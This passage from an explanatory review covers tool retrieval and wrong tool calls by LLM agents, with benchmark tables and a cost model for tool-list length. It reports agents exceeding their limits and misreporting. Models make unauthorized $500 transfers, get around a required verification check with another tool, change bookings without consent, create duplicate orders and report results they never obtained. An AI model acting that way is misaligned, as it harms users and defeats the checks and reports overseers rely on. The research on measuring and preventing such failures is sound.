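At Alibaba, Li and colleagues measured how often the results included a whole chain of tools. Creating a load balancer there, for example, typically requires a virtual network first. In each cell, the first figure is for a catalogue of 394 tools and the second is for one of 3,616.

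| Tools in the chain | One search | Model searches again for prerequisites | Stored chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.1%, 73.2% | 93.4%, 92.5% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 11.7%, 9.8% | 84.9%, 85.3% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 1.8%, 0% | 43.4%, 30.5% | 100%, 100% |
| 5 or more | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The decline is much steeper than Li and colleagues' explanation implies. They say the chances of finding each prerequisite multiply, because the model has to find one after another. If the model found each prerequisite 93% of the time, it would complete about 75% of five-tool chains, but it completed none. It made only about one extra search per request on average, so it probably stopped looking too soon.

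For the last column, the gateway works out in advance which tools need another tool's output and adds the whole chain to the search results. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the chains that count as correct appear to come from the same API specifications as the stored ones. Some chains also seem longer than a user would need. The chain for deleting an auto-provisioning group has 12 tools, including one for creating a network, which someone deleting an existing group presumably doesn't need.

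Stored chains also lengthen the list. Li and colleagues report no extra tokens for this method, but they count only the tokens used for further searches. Eleven added definitions would take roughly 5,000 to 15,000 tokens at the lengths they measured for networking tools.

### A new list for each step

An agent doesn't need all its tools at once. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025) makes a new list of tools before each step, using the request and every call the model has planned so far. Microsoft's retriever, TRACER, works similarly.

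In one example from the paper, a user wants a PDF summarized, the summary added to some notes, and the file emailed to a professor. The model has already planned to open the file and summarize it. A retriever that uses only the request returns those two functions again. One that uses only the last call returns seven functions, because people do many things after summarizing a PDF. The combined retriever returns the functions for adding to the notes, finding the email address and writing the email.

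The table shows how often the top suggestion was right on TinyAgent, a set of tasks for an assistant on a personal device.

| Retriever uses | Plans of 2 functions | Plans of 5 | Plans of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 50.0% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| Last call only | 44.6% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| Request and all earlier calls | 96.3% | 88.5% | 85.1% |

This approach keeps lists short without losing the later tools, but it depends on past examples. The best version became much less accurate with fewer than 1,000 examples, and it can't suggest a tool that appears in none of them.

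With this retriever, the small model Qwen3 4B chose the right function on 80.7% of steps, but only 16.9% of its plans had no errors. If errors at each step were independent, about 42% of four-function plans would have the right function at every step. Plans also needed correct arguments, which probably explains much of the difference.

A method with higher accuracy per step can still complete fewer plans. On a set of daily-life tasks, the even smaller Qwen3 0.6B chose correctly on 45.9% of steps with this version and completed 0.8% of plans. With a version that grouped similar past requests, it chose correctly on 23.7% of steps but completed 6.8% of plans.

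### What models do when the right tool is missing

A model whose list lacks the right tool can report that it's missing, skip the step, invent a tool or call the nearest match. *When2Call* (2025) points out that two earlier tests measured only whether the model made a call, so they couldn't distinguish a clear refusal from a made-up answer.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, took 200 BFCL conversations where a needed function was unavailable for one turn and searched the models' replies for phrases that signal a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro refused at some point in 66.5% of conversations, GPT-5.4 in 65.5%, GPT-5 in 40.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26.0%. The xLAM-2 models, trained specifically to call tools, refused in fewer than 20%.

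In a sample of 78 conversations where an xLAM-2 model didn't refuse, it called the missing function 92% of the time. In one, the user wanted to buy shares while `place_order` was unavailable. The model called it anyway with the right arguments, then called it again once it became available, which created a duplicate order. When Qwen3-8B was asked to fill a car's tank and start the engine but had no function for refuelling, it started the engine and never mentioned the fuel.

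BFCL's usual score leaves out much of this because it skips the turn with the missing function. With this scoring, one xLAM-2 model got 73.5% on these conversations, although it had refused in only 10% of them.

Models may call tools that aren't available because they expect certain names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced the right tool with one that did the same job under a different name. Four recent strong models then chose a wrong or unavailable tool on 19.6% to 31.4% of requests, up from 3.9% to 8.6%. Adding tools with similar names but different functions to the list raised the selection error rate of two smaller models by about 16 percentage points.

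Listing an irrelevant tool can also make a model less likely to decline a request it can't fulfil. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that required a specific missing tool. With no tools listed, Qwen3-8B invented one on 4.1% of requests. With one irrelevant tool listed, such as a calculator for a weather question, it misused that tool or invented another on 36.2%. When the model reasoned before answering, these rates were 5.4% and 56.8%. These are small models from 2025, but the results suggest that a shortlist of wrong tools can be worse than an empty one.

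Stronger models do better when the missing tool makes the whole task impossible. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or ask about. Of eight reasons to decline, a missing tool was the easiest for models to recognize. In pairs where they had completed the possible version, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined the impossible one every time. GPT-5.5 declined 77.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 46.4%. Each reason had only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

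Calling the nearest match for a missing tool is most dangerous when that tool is a safety check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote that a verification tool was missing and then made unauthorized $500 transfers. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool.

### What happens after a wrong pick

A program can reject a call to a tool that isn't on the list, but a well-formed call to the wrong tool on the list looks normal. If a model sends the sail question to `calc_area_triangle` and makes up sides of 4, 6 and 6 metres, the function returns 11.3 square metres. The right answer is 12, which is close enough that the user may never notice the error.

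In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, an automatic check caught most of the errors. Qwen3.5-9B failed 67 requests that it had got right before the tools changed, and the check missed only two of those bad calls. Among all the model's failures after the change, it missed 22 of 85 on one benchmark and 11 of 84 on BFCL. A stronger model makes fewer formatting mistakes, so errors that the check misses may make up a larger share of those that remain.

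Agents can't rely on a call's result to reveal a mistake. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and every response indicated success, even when the search was written incorrectly. The correct search returned 28,417 results. Using a hyphen instead of a comma in the employee range returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, and using "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none.

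These errors came from passing wrong arguments to the right tool, but calling the wrong tool can produce equally plausible results. Tests with faulty tools suggest that agents often accept whatever a tool returns. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from tool faults in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the setup. In 6% to 26% of runs, they confidently reported a result they had never obtained, usually because they had accepted bad data the first time they saw it.

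A warning may not be enough either. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on tools that returned wrong numbers without an error. Even after a warning, 70.1% of their answers were wrong. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, but the instruction had no effect without evidence of a fault.

### Choosing a length when wrong calls cost more

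End-to-end accuracy treats a wrong call and no call as equally bad. To weigh them separately, let a right call cost 0, no call cost 1 and a wrong call cost c. If "right" and "wrong" are the shares of requests that end in each kind of call, then:

```
average cost = 1 − right + (c − 1) × wrong

a longer list is worth it if
gain in right calls  >  (c − 1) × increase in wrong calls
```

When c is 1, this is the same as choosing the list with the highest end-to-end accuracy. As c rises, it takes more additional right calls to offset each additional wrong one.

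Alibaba's sweep provides a worked case. Out of 1,000 requests, going from 5 tools to 15 raises right calls from 757 to 814. Failures with the right tool listed rise from 107 to 168, while requests whose right tool is missing fall from 136 to 18. Assume that every failure with the right tool listed is a wrong call. The result then depends on how often the model calls another tool when the right one is missing:

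| Calls another tool when the right one is missing | Wrong calls with 5 tools | Wrong calls with 15 tools | 15 tools are better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 107 | 168 | c is below about 1.9 |
| Half the time | 175 | 177 | c is below about 30 |
| Always | 243 | 186 | c has any value from 1 up |

If a wrong call carries ten times the penalty of no call, going from 5 tools to 15 raises the total penalty from 1,206 to 1,698 for a model that never substitutes another tool when the right one is missing. For a model that always does, the total falls from 2,430 to 1,860. With this weighting, a short list is therefore better only if the model usually makes no call when the right tool is missing. Going from 15 tools to 50 is worse in every row, because right calls fall and wrong calls rise.

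### Confirmation and undo

Asking the user before each call turns some wrong calls into no call. If users catch a share g of them, the rule becomes:

```
gain in right calls  >  (1 − g) × (c − 1) × increase in wrong calls
```

With g at 80%, the limit in the first row rises from about 1.9 to 5.7. At c = 10, the 5-tool list is still better, but the costs are much closer, at about 436 and 488. These figures leave out the time users spend answering, and users who approve everything by habit will catch few mistakes.

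Some models don't reliably ask for the user's consent before changing a database, even when the rules require it. Zhao and colleagues checked for this in simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-5.4 asked every time, but Qwen3-14B asked before only 29% of its changes to airline bookings and 34% of its changes to shop orders. The benchmark's score doesn't measure consent, so developers who need consent should enforce it in the surrounding program.

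Being able to undo a call lowers c only for mistakes that someone notices. If c is 20 for an unnoticed wrong call and 2 for one that is noticed and undone, the average is 11 when people notice half of the wrong calls and about 18 when they notice a tenth. Undo therefore helps least when the wrong result looks plausible, which tends to happen when the model picks a tool similar to the right one.

In a task with several steps, a missing tool can also do as much harm as a wrong call. Liu and colleagues saw seven models cancel a flight before they detected that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent that can cancel a flight but has no tool for booking another could also leave a traveller stranded. The rule should count that outcome as c instead of 1, which favours a longer list. Alternatively, the agent could check that it has every tool it needs before making a call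 it can't undo.
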